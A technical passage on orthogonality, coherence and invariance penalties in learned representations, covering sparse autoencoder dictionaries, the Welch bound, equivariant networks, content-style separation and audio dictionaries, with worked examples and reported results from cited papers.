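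If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, two linear features with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ have covariance w₁ᵀΣw₂. This is zero when the two directions are orthogonal under an inner product weighted by Σ, a condition that *CausalAdv* (2021) connects to independence for Gaussian representations. For example, weight minus 0.8 times height is uncorrelated with height and measures whether a person is heavy for their height. Its direction is (−0.8, 1), about 129 degrees from the direction for height.

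*Neural Random Projection* (2020) uses orthogonal weights to obtain uncorrelated outputs, which works when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For other inputs, only the principal axes from PCA have both orthogonal directions and uncorrelated activations. For height and weight, these axes are the sum and the difference of the two. A strong penalty on both directions and activations would push a linear model towards those mixtures, even if they weren't the concepts a person wanted.

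Zero correlation is also weaker than independence. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, yet x determines x². Orthogonal activations can even imply dependence. The wheel and dog attributes in the FLINT example have orthogonal activations, (4, 0) and (0, 4), but their correlation is −1 because one is active exactly when the other is not.

*Deep Disentangled Representation Network for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) confuses orthogonality with independence. The network multiplies each of three representations, entry by entry, by its own learned vector. To make the representations independent, the inner products of these vectors are added to the loss. But if two representations both equal (s, s) and their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the results are (s, 0) and (0, s), which are orthogonal even though they contain the same number.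 The formula also adds the inner products without squaring them, so opposite vectors receive a lower penalty than orthogonal ones. Removing the term raised the prediction error on one benchmark from 1.168 to 1.324, so the term helped prediction, but it has not been established that independence is the reason.

### More atoms than dimensions

At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries usually have many more than d atoms, so some atoms must overlap. The *coherence* of a dictionary is the mean squared inner product between distinct unit-length atoms, and the Welch bound gives its lowest possible value. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives a short derivation.

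Let D be the matrix whose N columns are the atoms, and let G = DᵀD. Each diagonal entry of G is 1, so the eigenvalues of G sum to N. Because the atoms lie in d dimensions, at most d of these eigenvalues are not zero. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a fixed total of N, that sum is lowest when d eigenvalues all equal N/d, and it is then N²/d. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining entries gives

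coherence ≥ (N²/d − N) / (N(N − 1)) = (N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

Three atoms in a plane have a coherence of at least 1/4. Atoms 120 degrees apart reach this minimum, since each cosine is −0.5, whose square is 1/4. Datta and colleagues show that, in general, a dictionary reaches the lower bound only if its atoms cover all directions evenly.

Miller and colleagues applied a direction penalty to a language-model dictionary with 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. The bound for this shape is 63,232 / (2,304 × 65,535), or about 0.00042, which corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.02, or an angle of nearly 89 degrees. To save computation, they evaluated the penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen atoms at each step. The atoms in any one sample could in principle be exactly orthogonal, which is impossible for the whole dictionary.

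An overlap of 0.02 is small for one pair, but each atom can disturb the readings of 65,535 others. After a push of size 1 along one atom, the squared changes in all the other readings add up to at least (N − d)/d on average, or about 27. Such dictionaries are still usable because few atoms are active at once. If 20 atoms each have an activation of 1 and their overlaps have random signs, they disturb the reading of an inactive atom by about 0.02 × √20, or 0.09.

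Even well-spaced features need to be sparsely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that three vectors at 120 degrees sum to zero, so activating all three equally looks the same as activating none. A theorem that Miller and colleagues restate guarantees a unique answer if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms are active, where μ is the largest absolute inner product in the dictionary. If every pair in their dictionary had an overlap of 0.0205, the guarantee would cover 24 active atoms. A single pair 60 degrees apart would reduce that to one, even though one such pair among two billion would barely change the average coherence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and other methods can often recover more active atoms.

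A dictionary can also have low coherence without being meaningful. The average squared inner product of two random directions is 1/d, which for this shape is only 4% above the Welch bound. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) extended the comparison to readings made with separate vectors, as in the last row of the table above. The same bound applies to these readings once each reading vector is scaled so that its inner product with its own atom is 1. With the best such vectors, random dictionaries came within 0.05% of the bound. Forty published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders, exceeded it by 0.55% to 20%.

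To find the cause of the extra overlap, Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on a language model and, in the same way, on a copy with random weights. With the random copy, the overlap fell to within 0.65% of the bound. The extra overlap therefore came from what the language model had learned, and a penalty strong enough to remove it could also remove some of that learned structure.

### Satisfying the penalty without separating anything

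*Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding* (Burns, Sarna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether orthogonality could separate two concepts without labels. The researchers placed handwritten digits on photographs and trained a network to give similar representations to pairs of pictures with the same digit and the same kind of background. The representation had two blocks of eight numbers, one meant to hold the digit and the other the background. To encourage this separation, the researchers added the absolute cosine between the blocks to the loss.

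This penalty compares two blocks as vectors, and it can be low even when it hasn't separated their information. Suppose each block has only two numbers, and the first block is (a, b). If the second block is (−b, a), which is the first rotated by 90 degrees, their inner product is −ab + ab = 0 for every picture, although both blocks contain the same information. The penalty can also be low because one block has become random, since random vectors tend to have small cosines with other vectors.

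Both kinds of failure appeared when the task was to separate the digit from its position. In one run, accuracy from the whole representation fell close to guessing, at 11.7% for digits and 12.6% for positions. In another, each block alone still gave the position with 99.7% accuracy.

To fix this, Burns and colleagues randomly reordered the entries of one block before computing the cosine. Reordering (a, b) to (b, a) makes its inner product with (−b, a) equal to a² − b², which is usually not zero, so the turned copy is usually penalized. However, the inner product is zero under every ordering only if all the entries of one block are equal, and that block would then hold one number instead of eight. The penalty can therefore discourage copies, but it can't be zero under every ordering for a useful pair of blocks.

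The table shows results for digits and backgrounds, all at the same penalty weight. A gap is the difference in accuracy between the two blocks, in percentage points. Larger gaps are better, provided one block is more accurate for digits and the other for backgrounds.

| | Digit accuracy, both blocks | Background accuracy, both blocks | Digit gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with labels, no penalty | 97.3 | 64.5 | 85.6 | 54.4 |
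| Orthogonality penalty | 69.3 | 59.6 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Orthogonality penalty with reordering | 97.2 | 61.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Second-derivative penalty | 93.6 | 56.3 | 17.2 | 8.5 |

Reordering restored the accuracy but hardly separated the concepts. In five reruns of this version from other random starts, only one gave the wanted pattern, and that run's background gap was 0.3 points. The version in the last row penalises interactions between the blocks in the training loss. Burns and colleagues estimated these interactions from products of the loss's derivatives. This penalty gave the wanted pattern in four of five reruns, but its average gaps over all six runs were only 7.6 and 3.2 points.

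## How an invariance penalty works, with rotated images as the example

An orthogonality penalty compares two features with each other. An invariance penalty compares one feature with itself, on an input x and on a transformed copy Tx:

P = the mean of (φ(Tx) − φ(x))² over sampled inputs x and transformations T.

The transformation T might rotate a photograph by a random angle or delay a recording by a fraction of a second. For a model with several features, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's value on the original input and its value on the transformed one. Computing it doesn't require labels for the concepts.

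Suppose a feature for "cup" has the value 4 on an upright photograph and 1 on a tilted copy. The penalty for this pair is (4 − 1)² = 9. Its gradient is 6 with respect to the first value and −6 with respect to the second. If training could change the two values directly, gradient descent would lower the first and raise the second by equal amounts until they met at 2.5. The penalty is zero for any two equal values, so it does not favor 4 for both photographs, which a person would prefer.

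### Averaging and built-in invariance

A common alternative is data augmentation, where a classifier is trained on rotated copies of each picture with the same label. This encourages the classifier to give the same output at every angle, but its internal features can still change with the angle. One feature might detect upright cups and another tilted cups, and both could count towards the label "cup".

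Averaging makes a feature exactly invariant. For quarter turns, the new feature is

φ̄(x) = ¼ (φ(x) + φ(R₉₀x) + φ(R₁₈₀x) + φ(R₂₇₀x)),

where R₉₀x is the picture turned by 90 degrees, and so on. Turning the picture by 90 degrees only reorders the four terms. If the original feature has the values 4, 1, 0 and 1 at the four angles, the average is 1.5 at each of them. Taking the maximum instead gives 4. Either way, the network has to process four pictures instead of one.

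This works because the four turns form a *group*, which means that combining any two gives another of the four, and each can be undone by one of them. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way don't form a group, since two of them can add up to 60 degrees, so averaging over them gives only approximate invariance. A penalty can use any set of transformations, but it also usually gives only approximate invariance.

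Some architectures build the symmetry into every layer. Each layer is *equivariant*, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output, and pooling over positions and orientations at the end makes the result invariant. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes a vision transformer with layers that are equivariant to rotations and reflections. Such designs help most when data are scarce. In *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026), equivariant transformers were clearly more accurate than an ordinary one after training on 10% of the data, but almost equally accurate after training on all of it.

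### Collapse to a constant feature

A feature that equals 3 for every picture has an invariance penalty of zero and contains no information. Training on the penalty alone can therefore *collapse* to constant features. Shrinking a feature also lowers the penalty, since halving all its values divides the penalty by four.

Something else in the loss or the architecture has to make collapse costly. A classification or reconstruction term does this, because constant features can't distinguish one picture from another. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, describe several methods for training without labels or reconstruction. Contrastive learning pulls together the features of two versions of one picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. A widely used contrastive loss, InfoNCE, compares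 each picture's similarity to its own transformed copy with its similarity to every copy in the batch:

loss for picture i = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and the copy of picture j. If all features are constant, all the similarities are equal, and in a batch of 128 pictures the loss is log 128, or 4.85. It approaches zero only if each picture is much more similar to its own copy than to the others.

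Another method, Barlow Twins, combines invariance with a form of orthogonality. It computes the correlation between each feature on the original pictures and each feature on the transformed ones, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. Pushing the diagonal entries towards one makes each feature correlate with itself across the two versions, which a constant feature can't do because it doesn't vary. Pushing the other entries towards zero discourages duplicate features. BYOL and SimSiam have no term that decorrelates features, and instead prevent collapse by blocking gradients through one of the two copies of the network.

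### One concept split between two attributes

Suppose a photograph shows a wheel with three spokes, one pointing straight up. Rotating the photograph by 180 degrees makes that spoke point down, so a network can learn separate attributes for the upright and upside-down wheel, even though a person would want a single attribute for "wheel".

The table compares four ways three attributes might respond to the two wheel pictures and a picture of a dog. The entropy column gives FLINT's terms for conciseness and diversity, without the η term. The last column gives the invariance penalty for 180-degree turns, averaged over the three pictures, assuming the dog picture produces the same activations either way up. Lower is better in both columns.

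| | Upright wheel | Upside-down wheel | Dog | Entropy terms | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute per orientation | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) | −0.57 | 21.3 |
| Two attributes share both wheels | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 2) | (0, 4, 0) | 0.85 | 0 |
| One attribute for both wheels | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | −0.16 | 0 |
| First attribute responds to everything | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 0.35 | 0 |

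In the first row, the two wheel attributes have activations of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) over the three pictures. Their inner product is zero, so a penalty on overlapping activations would not penalize the split. The entropy terms reward the split because it brings the third attribute into use. Only the invariance penalty counts against it. If that penalty's weight is above about 0.02, using one attribute for both wheels gives a lower total loss than splitting them.

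The invariance penalty completes only part of the merger. It removes the dependence on orientation by pulling each attribute towards the average of its two values. This leads to the second row, where two identical attributes both respond to both wheels. Averaging each attribute over the two orientations would have the same result. As before, the entropy terms penalise duplicates and an attribute that responds to everything, which here removes the duplicate and prevents collapse.

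### What an invariant code loses

If a picture and its rotated copy have the same code, a decoder must output the same image for both. The output that minimizes squared error is the average of the two pictures, which is blurry. Strict invariance therefore conflicts with a reconstruction term such as FLINT's.

Lohit and Trivedi (2020), in *Rotation-Invariant Autoencoders for Signals on Spheres*, measured the effect. Their inputs were images on the surface of a sphere, like those from a 360-degree camera. The encoder used equivariant layers and then integrated over all 3D rotations, so its code of 120 numbers was invariant by construction. Because the code didn't contain the input's orientation, they rotated the decoder's output to match the input as closely as possible before computing the squared error, to avoid penalising the decoder for a difference in orientation.

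The test used handwritten digits projected onto a sphere and randomly rotated. With the aligned loss, the reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.5 decibels, where higher is better. With ordinary squared error, the ratio was 10.4 decibels, compared with 18.2 when all the digits were upright. The aligned loss produced recognisable digits, but at arbitrary angles.

The invariant code was useful when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of the training digits, a linear classifier on the code recognised 63.7% of test digits, compared with 33.9% for a network trained only on the labelled digits. With all the labels, the fully supervised network recognised 95.7%, compared with 89.4% for the classifier on the code.

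The codes for sixes and nines also overlapped considerably when Lohit and Trivedi plotted them in two dimensions. If turning a six by 180 degrees produces a nine, a rotation-invariant feature must have the same value for both. A penalty restricted to rotations of up to 30 degrees would not require this, but it would also allow separate features for upright and upside-down wheels. The choice of angles therefore depends on whether orientation is part of the concept.

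### Separate coordinates for identity and pose

Equivariance offers a way to keep the orientation without mixing it into every feature. A code f is equivariant if transforming the input changes the code in a matching way:

f(Tx) = F f(x),

where F is the transformation of the code that corresponds to T. Invariance is the special case in which F leaves the code unchanged. For example, a code for a cup might be (s, cos θ, sin θ), where s is the cup's size and θ is its tilt. Turning the photograph by 30 degrees leaves s alone and rotates the other two numbers by 30 degrees around a circle. A person who wants the size can read the first coordinate, and a decoder can use the other two to draw the cup at the correct angle. The tilt takes up two coordinates because a single number would have to jump from 360 to 0 at some point, even though the pictures on either side of the jump are nearly identical.

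In *Interpretable Transformations with Encoder-Decoder Networks*, Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2017) trained networks to produce codes of this kind. Each training example was a picture, a transformed version and the angle between them. The encoder converted the first picture into a code, a fixed layer multiplied the code by the rotation matrix for the known angle, and the decoder had to produce the second picture from the result. This required the encoder to learn a code that rotates with the object.

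Invariant features come from the same code. Worrall and colleagues divided it into short vectors that all turn by the same angle. If R is the rotation matrix and e₁ and e₂ are two of these vectors, then

(Re₁)ᵀ(Re₂) = e₁ᵀRᵀRe₂ = e₁ᵀe₂,

so their inner product doesn't change. For example, two vectors at 20 and 65 degrees move to 50 and 95 degrees after a turn of 30 degrees, and the angle between them is still 45 degrees.

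They used these inner products to classify rotated handwritten digits, and found that adding an invariance penalty on them helped. The error was 2.14%, compared with 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network and 3.50% for one trained with augmented data. Several networks designed for rotation did better, with errors as low as 1.16%.

Worrall and colleagues also trained a network on 240 views of each of 1,000 computer-generated faces, varying the head's angle and the lighting. For moderate changes, the invariant features from different views of one face remained more similar to each other than to those of another face. This similarity broke down for large head turns, especially up and down, but the features stayed invariant to lighting even beyond the range used in training. Turning a head is harder to model than turning a photograph because it reveals parts of the face that the first picture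 doesn't show. The method needs known transformations that cover the whole range of interest, and it can't handle mirror images because its codes have to change smoothly.

*Orientation-Disentangled Unsupervised Representation Learning for Computational Pathology* (Lafarge, Pluim and Veta, 2020) separated orientation from other factors in microscope images of cells. A cell's angle in these images is arbitrary because it depends on how the tissue lay on the slide. The paper's autoencoder used rotation-equivariant layers with eight orientations and averaged over the orientations to obtain 32 invariant variables. Another 32 variables were angles, which shift together when the image turns. Changing only the angles rotated the generated cell, while changing only the invariant variables altered properties such as the staining and the thickness of the nucleus's boundary.

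They trained the autoencoder on cells from 148 breast cancer cases, holding out 22 cases for testing. They then used the average code of each case's cells to predict a pathologist's grade for how abnormal the nuclei looked. Using the invariant variables instead of an ordinary autoencoder's code raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.038, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invariant variables didn't significantly improve predictions of how fast the tumour was growing. With only 22 test cases, even the first gain is modest evidence that they help. Adding measurements of the nuclei's area improved both predictions, so the learned code evidently didn't represent area well enough for the classifier to use it.

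### Measuring whether a code turns correctly

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned equivariance itself into a penalty. Their method takes several pictures of an object at known angles, turns each code back by its picture's angle, and measures how far the results are from their mean. If R(−α) is the rotation that undoes an angle α, the penalty is

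P = the mean of ‖R(−α)f(x) − m‖² over pictures x with angle α,

where m is the mean of the codes after turning them back. For training, they adjusted m so that it also lies on the circle.

Suppose four pictures show an object at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Turning each code back by its picture's angle gives (1, 0) every time, so the penalty is zero. If the code were (1, 0) for all four pictures, turning it back by the four angles would give four different points around the circle. Their mean would be (0, 0), and the penalty would be 1. A constant code therefore satisfies an invariance penalty but not this one, provided the code has to stay on the circle rather than shrink to zero.

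The resulting autoencoder places each cyclic factor, such as an angle or a hue, on its own circle. For collections of different objects, it adds five ordinary coordinates for the object's identity. The table gives equivariance scores based on the same measure, where zero is best. The standard methods are six autoencoders without circular coordinates.

| Dataset | What varies | Best of six standard methods | Circular code, no angle labels | Circular code, all images labelled |
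|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Horizontal and vertical position | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.000 |
| Arrow | Angle and colour | 1.013 | 1.627 | 0.000 |
| Airplane | Viewing angle and colour | 1.289 | 1.165 | 0.132 |
| ModelNet40 | Viewing angle and airplane model | 0.281 | 0.731 | 0.041 |
| COIL-100 | Viewing angle and object | 0.406 | 0.515 | 0.112 |

Circular coordinates alone did worse than the best standard method on four of the five datasets. The improvement came from the labels, which in the first three datasets recorded only the transformation between two pictures. Good scores there required a moderate number of labels, with pairs covering 12.5% of the airplane pictures, 25% of the squares and 37.5% of the arrows. This fits an earlier proof, which Tonnaer and colleagues cite, that a model can't infer such codes from unlabelled pictures.

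The comparison favours their method, which was trained to minimise nearly the same quantity as the score, while the standard methods had no information about the symmetry. Still, the separation let them use the model trained on COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, to generate one object from regularly spaced angles by holding the identity coordinates fixed and moving around the circle. The standard autoencoders had no known path through their codes that would do this.

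### When transformed pairs isolate content from style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved something the earlier results don't establish, that under certain conditions an invariant code contains everything the transformation leaves unchanged. They divide the factors behind each picture into *content* c, which the transformation never changes, and *style* s, which it may change. A picture is x = f(c, s), and its transformed version is x̃ = f(c, s̃). If rotating a photograph changed only a cup's tilt, tilt would be style, and the cup's size and colour would be content.

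Let n be the number of content factors, and let g be an encoder with n outputs between 0 and 1. The loss is

L = the mean of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they are spread evenly over all possible values. The theorem states that at the minimum of L, the outputs are an invertible function of the content. They contain all of the content and none of the style.

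The proof first shows that the outputs of a perfect solution can depend only on content. If they depended on style, some pairs that differ in style would have different outputs, and the first term would be greater than zero, but a perfect solution makes that term zero. The entropy term then prevents the encoder from discarding content, since outputs that left out part of it couldn't fill all n dimensions evenly. Contrastive learning approximates this loss, because pushing different pictures apart spreads out their codes.

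The theorem doesn't require the factors to be independent, but it does require that the picture determines its factors, that every style factor has some chance of changing, and that n is known. In the experiments, an encoder with too few outputs learned a mixture of part of the content, and one with too many used the spare outputs for style. The theorem applies only to the content as a block, so the outputs could still mix size and colour.

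In a simulation with five content and five style factors, the code explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every setting. When the factors were independent, it explained only 7% of the variation in style. This rose to 80% when style partly depended on content, because content then helped predict style.

The results were less clean for images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes with seven classes of objects, trained encoders on transformed pairs, and tested what they could predict from the codes. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect.

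| How the two pictures in a pair differ | Object's class | Object's position | Object's rotation | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Only the object turned, scene rendered again | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Small crops with distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

Rotating the whole picture removed information about the object's rotation from the code, as intended, but it also moved the object within the frame, so the code lost the object's position too. The code retained the background colour almost perfectly and the object's class poorly, even though rotation changes neither. The background colour was apparently an easier way to tell pictures apart. Distorting the colours removed that shortcut, and adding cropping made the class fully recoverable. An invariance penalty for rotation therefore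 doesn't ensure that a feature represents the object, because rotation also leaves many other properties of a picture unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoders with built-in symmetry

The split-wheel problem also arises when researchers try to interpret an already trained vision model. If the model isn't invariant, the same object produces different activations at different angles, and a sparse autoencoder may need a separate atom for each angle. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) replaces these with one atom and a shared rule for turning it.

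They trained the autoencoder in two independent steps. In the first, the encoder E learned features that stay the same when the input turns. Let a(x) be the model's activations on picture x, and let Tx be the turned picture. One version of the loss is

L = L_SAE(a(x)) + λ‖E(a(x)) − E(a(Tx))‖²,

where L_SAE is the reconstruction error on the picture in its reference orientation. The second term is an invariance penalty on the features. Because the first term covers only the reference orientation, it prevents collapse without requiring the features to encode the angle.

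In the second step, they learned a matrix M that predicts how the vision model's activations change when the picture turns by 90 degrees, so that a(Tx) ≈ Ma(x). If d is the atom for an upright wheel, Md is the atom after one quarter turn and M²d the atom after two. The feature's value stays the same, and M accounts for the orientation. This works only if turning a picture has a roughly linear effect on the activations. In two small autoencoders and a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs, the learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in the activations of transformed pictures.

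Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial data with known features in 16 dimensions. As they raised the number of features to 32, which made overlap unavoidable, their autoencoders recovered the true directions and detected active features better than ordinary sparse autoencoders did, but reconstructed the inputs less accurately. They suggest this is probably because the ordinary ones learn atoms that match no true feature but help reconstruct many different inputs.

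They then trained classifiers to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about pictures containing four of eight possible shapes, such as whether a shape was present or facing a certain way. For all three vision models, classifiers that used the equivariant autoencoders had the highest accuracy, averaged over the types of question. They were more accurate even than classifiers that used an ordinary sparse autoencoder with four times as many features, enough for a separate copy of each feature at every quarter turn. The equivariant autoencoders' features were also more useful on photographs of galaxies and cells, although reconstruction was again worse.

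These tests measure how much information a classifier can extract, not whether a person can understand a feature. Classifiers trained directly on the vision model's activations were often more accurate than those trained on features from any of the sparse autoencoders, even though the raw activations are no easier to understand.

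## Orthogonal and shift-invariant dictionaries for sound

Delaying a bark by half a second does not change what it is, just as tilting a wheel does not. Sound features can also overlap, as image features do. Some audio dictionaries let a person listen to a single atom.

### Atoms that a person can hear

A *spectrogram* shows the strength of each frequency in a recording over time. To compute it, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and applies a Fourier transform to each one, which describes the window as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in its cycle). The spectrogram keeps only the magnitudes.

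*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) approximates a spectrogram X by a product of two matrices without negative entries:

X ≈ WH.

Each column of W is an atom, a spectrum that gives the strength of every frequency in one kind of sound. The matching row of H holds the atom's activations, which give its loudness in each window. Suppose there are three frequency bands, ordered from low to high, and two atoms: a note (2, 1, 0) and a hiss (0, 1, 1). In a window where both have an activation of 1, the spectrogram's column is their sum, (2, 2, 1).

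To play the note without the hiss, the software works out the note's share of each entry. In this window the note accounts for all of the low band, half of the middle band and none of the high band. Multiplying the recorded spectrogram by these shares leaves the note's part, and an inverse Fourier transform, using the phases of the original recording, converts it back into sound. For atom k with spectrum wₖ and activations hₖ, the formula is

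Xₖ = X × wₖhₖᵀ / Σₗ wₗhₗᵀ,

where the multiplication and division act on each entry separately. Since no entry is negative, every share lies between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. With negative entries, atoms could cancel one another. For instance, (2, 1, 0) is also the sum of (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), but no sound has a strength of −1 at some frequency.

Non-negative atoms are orthogonal only if they have no frequency in common, which is often the wrong constraint for music. A note at 220 hertz has overtones at 440, 660 and 880 hertz, and so on. The note an octave higher contains only multiples of 440 hertz, all of which also occur in the lower note. A strong orthogonality penalty would push the atoms for these two notes towards spectra that no instrument produces.

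### One dictionary for each class of sound

Rida, Hérault and Gasso (2018), in *An efficient supervised dictionary learning method for audio signal recognition*, penalised overlap only between atoms for different classes. Their method learns a dictionary D_c for each class c, such as "bus" or "restaurant". The full dictionary D places all of these side by side. Let x be a training clip with label y, let a be its list of coefficients over the full dictionary, and let a_c be the part of that list for class c. The loss has five terms, of which the first four are sums over all training clips:

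- **Global reconstruction,** ‖x − Da‖²: all the atoms together should rebuild the clip.
- **Class-specific reconstruction,** ‖x − D_y a_y‖²: the atoms for the clip's own class should rebuild it without help.
- **Sparsity,** the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients: each clip should need few atoms.
- **Suppression of other classes,** the sum of ‖a_c‖² over every class c other than y: a bus clip should not use restaurant atoms.
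- **Orthogonality between dictionaries,** the sum of ‖D_cᵀD_c′‖² over all pairs of different classes: atoms for one class should have small inner products with atoms for another.

The orthogonality term does not penalise overlap between atoms of the same class, so two atoms for "bus" can be as similar as needed to fit the data. A constraint keeps each atom's norm at or below one. Atoms with smaller norms would lower the orthogonality term, but they would also need larger coefficients, which the sparsity term penalises.

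Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the coefficients with the dictionaries fixed. The second keeps the coefficients fixed, updates the atoms by gradient descent, and scales down any whose norm is too large. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the coefficients.

The orthogonality term matters most for new clips, because their labels are unknown and their coefficients have to come from reconstruction and sparsity alone. If the bus and car dictionaries each contained an atom for the same engine hum, either atom could reconstruct the hum in a bus clip, and the coefficients would not show which vehicle made it.

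Rida and colleagues tested the method on two collections of 30-second recordings of places, and on 2,156 synthetic chords of 14 types. Rida (2021) later published the same scores with further comparisons. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Rouen, 19 places | East Anglia, 10 places | Chords, linear classifier | Chords, polynomial classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dictionaries | 71 | 97 | 66 | – |
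| Spectrogram averaged over time | 85 | 97 | 14 | 72 |
| MFCCs, a standard summary of a spectrum's shape | 67 | 100 | – | – |
| Gradient features borrowed from image recognition | 86 | 97 | – | – |
| Strength of each of the 12 pitch classes | – | – | 19 | 70 |
| Strength at 96 note frequencies | – | – | 15 | 74 |

On chords, the dictionaries were much more accurate than hand-made features with a linear classifier, but less accurate than all three hand-made features with a polynomial classifier. On the Rouen recordings, averaging the spectrogram over time scored 14 points higher than the dictionaries. The East Anglia scores are hard to interpret because each place has only one four-minute recording, cut into eight clips, so its training and test clips came from the same recording.

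None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the orthogonality penalty, because the researchers chose its weight from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and never trained with a weight of zero. When they measured how similar the finished dictionaries were, those for chords were clearly different from one another, but some of those for the Rouen recordings remained similar. Rida concluded that keeping dictionaries apart is hardly feasible with many classes. The choice of classes may also have contributed, since they include both the Paris and Rouen metros, and both ordinary and high-speed trains.

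The dictionaries were all designed to separate classes rather than to be interpretable. They can contain negative entries, so a person could not necessarily play the atoms as sound, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could tell what an atom represented. Separating classes can even make interpretation harder. For example, an engine hum that occurs in buses, cars and trains is a natural concept, but the penalty discourages each of those classes from having an atom for it.

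Musical concepts overlap in the same way. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022), in *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, learned a direction for each of 3,635 playlists from a streaming service by training a linear classifier to separate the playlist's songs from others. The classifiers averaged 83.8% accuracy on held-out songs. Many related concepts had similar directions, and Afchar and colleagues used this similarity to arrange the concepts in a hierarchy, in which broad genres branch into narrower ones. An orthogonality penalty would have removed the information that this hierarchy depends on.

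### Why linear features cannot ignore a shift in time

Rida and colleagues' loss has no invariance term, although both of their tasks call for invariance. The place where a clip was recorded does not depend on when the clip begins, and a chord's type does not depend on its root note. Linear features cannot be both orthogonal and invariant to time shifts.

Suppose a recording consists of N numbers, x₁ to x_N. A *circular shift* moves each number one place later and moves the last number to the front. A linear feature is a weighted sum,

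φ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N.

Suppose that φ is invariant, and take a recording that is silent except for a click of size 1 at position t. Its feature value is wₜ. After the shift, the click is at position t + 1, and the value is wₜ₊₁. Invariance requires these to be equal for every t, so all the weights equal the same number w, and

φ(x) = w(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) = wN × (the mean of x).

A linear feature that is invariant to every circular shift must weight all N samples of a recording equally, so it is a multiple of the mean. Two such features, with weights (a, a, …, a) and (b, b, …, b), have inner product Nab. They are orthogonal only if a or b is zero, which makes one of the features zero for every recording. If a model with linear features had strong penalties of both kinds, the invariance penalty would make every feature a multiple of the mean, and the orthogonality penalty would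 shrink all but one of them to zero.

The remaining feature, the mean, is nearly useless for sound. A microphone records how air pressure moves above and below its normal level, so the mean is close to zero for a bark, a siren or silence.

Spectrograms allow more invariant features, because a shift in time moves the windows but not the frequencies. The mean of each frequency over time is therefore invariant, and the means for different frequencies are orthogonal. Together they form the averaged spectrogram that did so well on the Rouen recordings. But they contain no information about order, so a rising siren and a falling one can have the same averages. If the features must also be invariant to shifts along the frequency axis, only the overall mean is left.

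### Invariance from magnitudes

Lattner, Dörfler and Arzt (2019), in *Learning Complex Basis Functions for Invariant Representations of Audio*, avoided this limit by adding a nonlinear step, which takes the magnitudes of complex numbers as features. For a pure tone, the real part compares the recording with a cosine wave and the imaginary part compares it with a sine wave. When the tone starts later, one part grows as the other shrinks, but the magnitude, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, stays the same.

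The general result covers any orthogonal transformation ψ, meaning one that preserves inner products. Circular shifts qualify, since they only reorder the numbers. Such a transformation has the form

ψ(x) = W*DWx.

Here W is a *unitary* matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation matrix, whose inverse is its conjugate transpose W*. D is a diagonal matrix. Its entries λⱼ all have magnitude 1, because ψ does not change lengths. Mathematicians say that W *diagonalises* ψ. The proof that the magnitudes |Wx| are invariant takes three lines:

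Wψ(x) = WW*DWx = DWx,

so the jth entry of Wψ(x) is λⱼ(Wx)ⱼ,

and its magnitude is |λⱼ| |(Wx)ⱼ| = |(Wx)ⱼ|.

For circular shifts, W is the Fourier transform, and the same W works for every shift. The rows of W are orthogonal, so this construction combines orthogonal directions with invariant features. The earlier limit does not apply because the invariance comes from taking magnitudes, not from the linear step.

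However, taking magnitudes discards more than the timing. The table shows the Fourier coefficients of three short signals, without the constant factor that makes the transform unitary.

| Signal | Fourier coefficients | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | 3, 1 − 2i, −1, 1 + 2i | 3, 2.24, 1, 2.24 |
| (0, 1, 2, 0) | 3, −2 − i, 1, −2 + i | 3, 2.24, 1, 2.24 |
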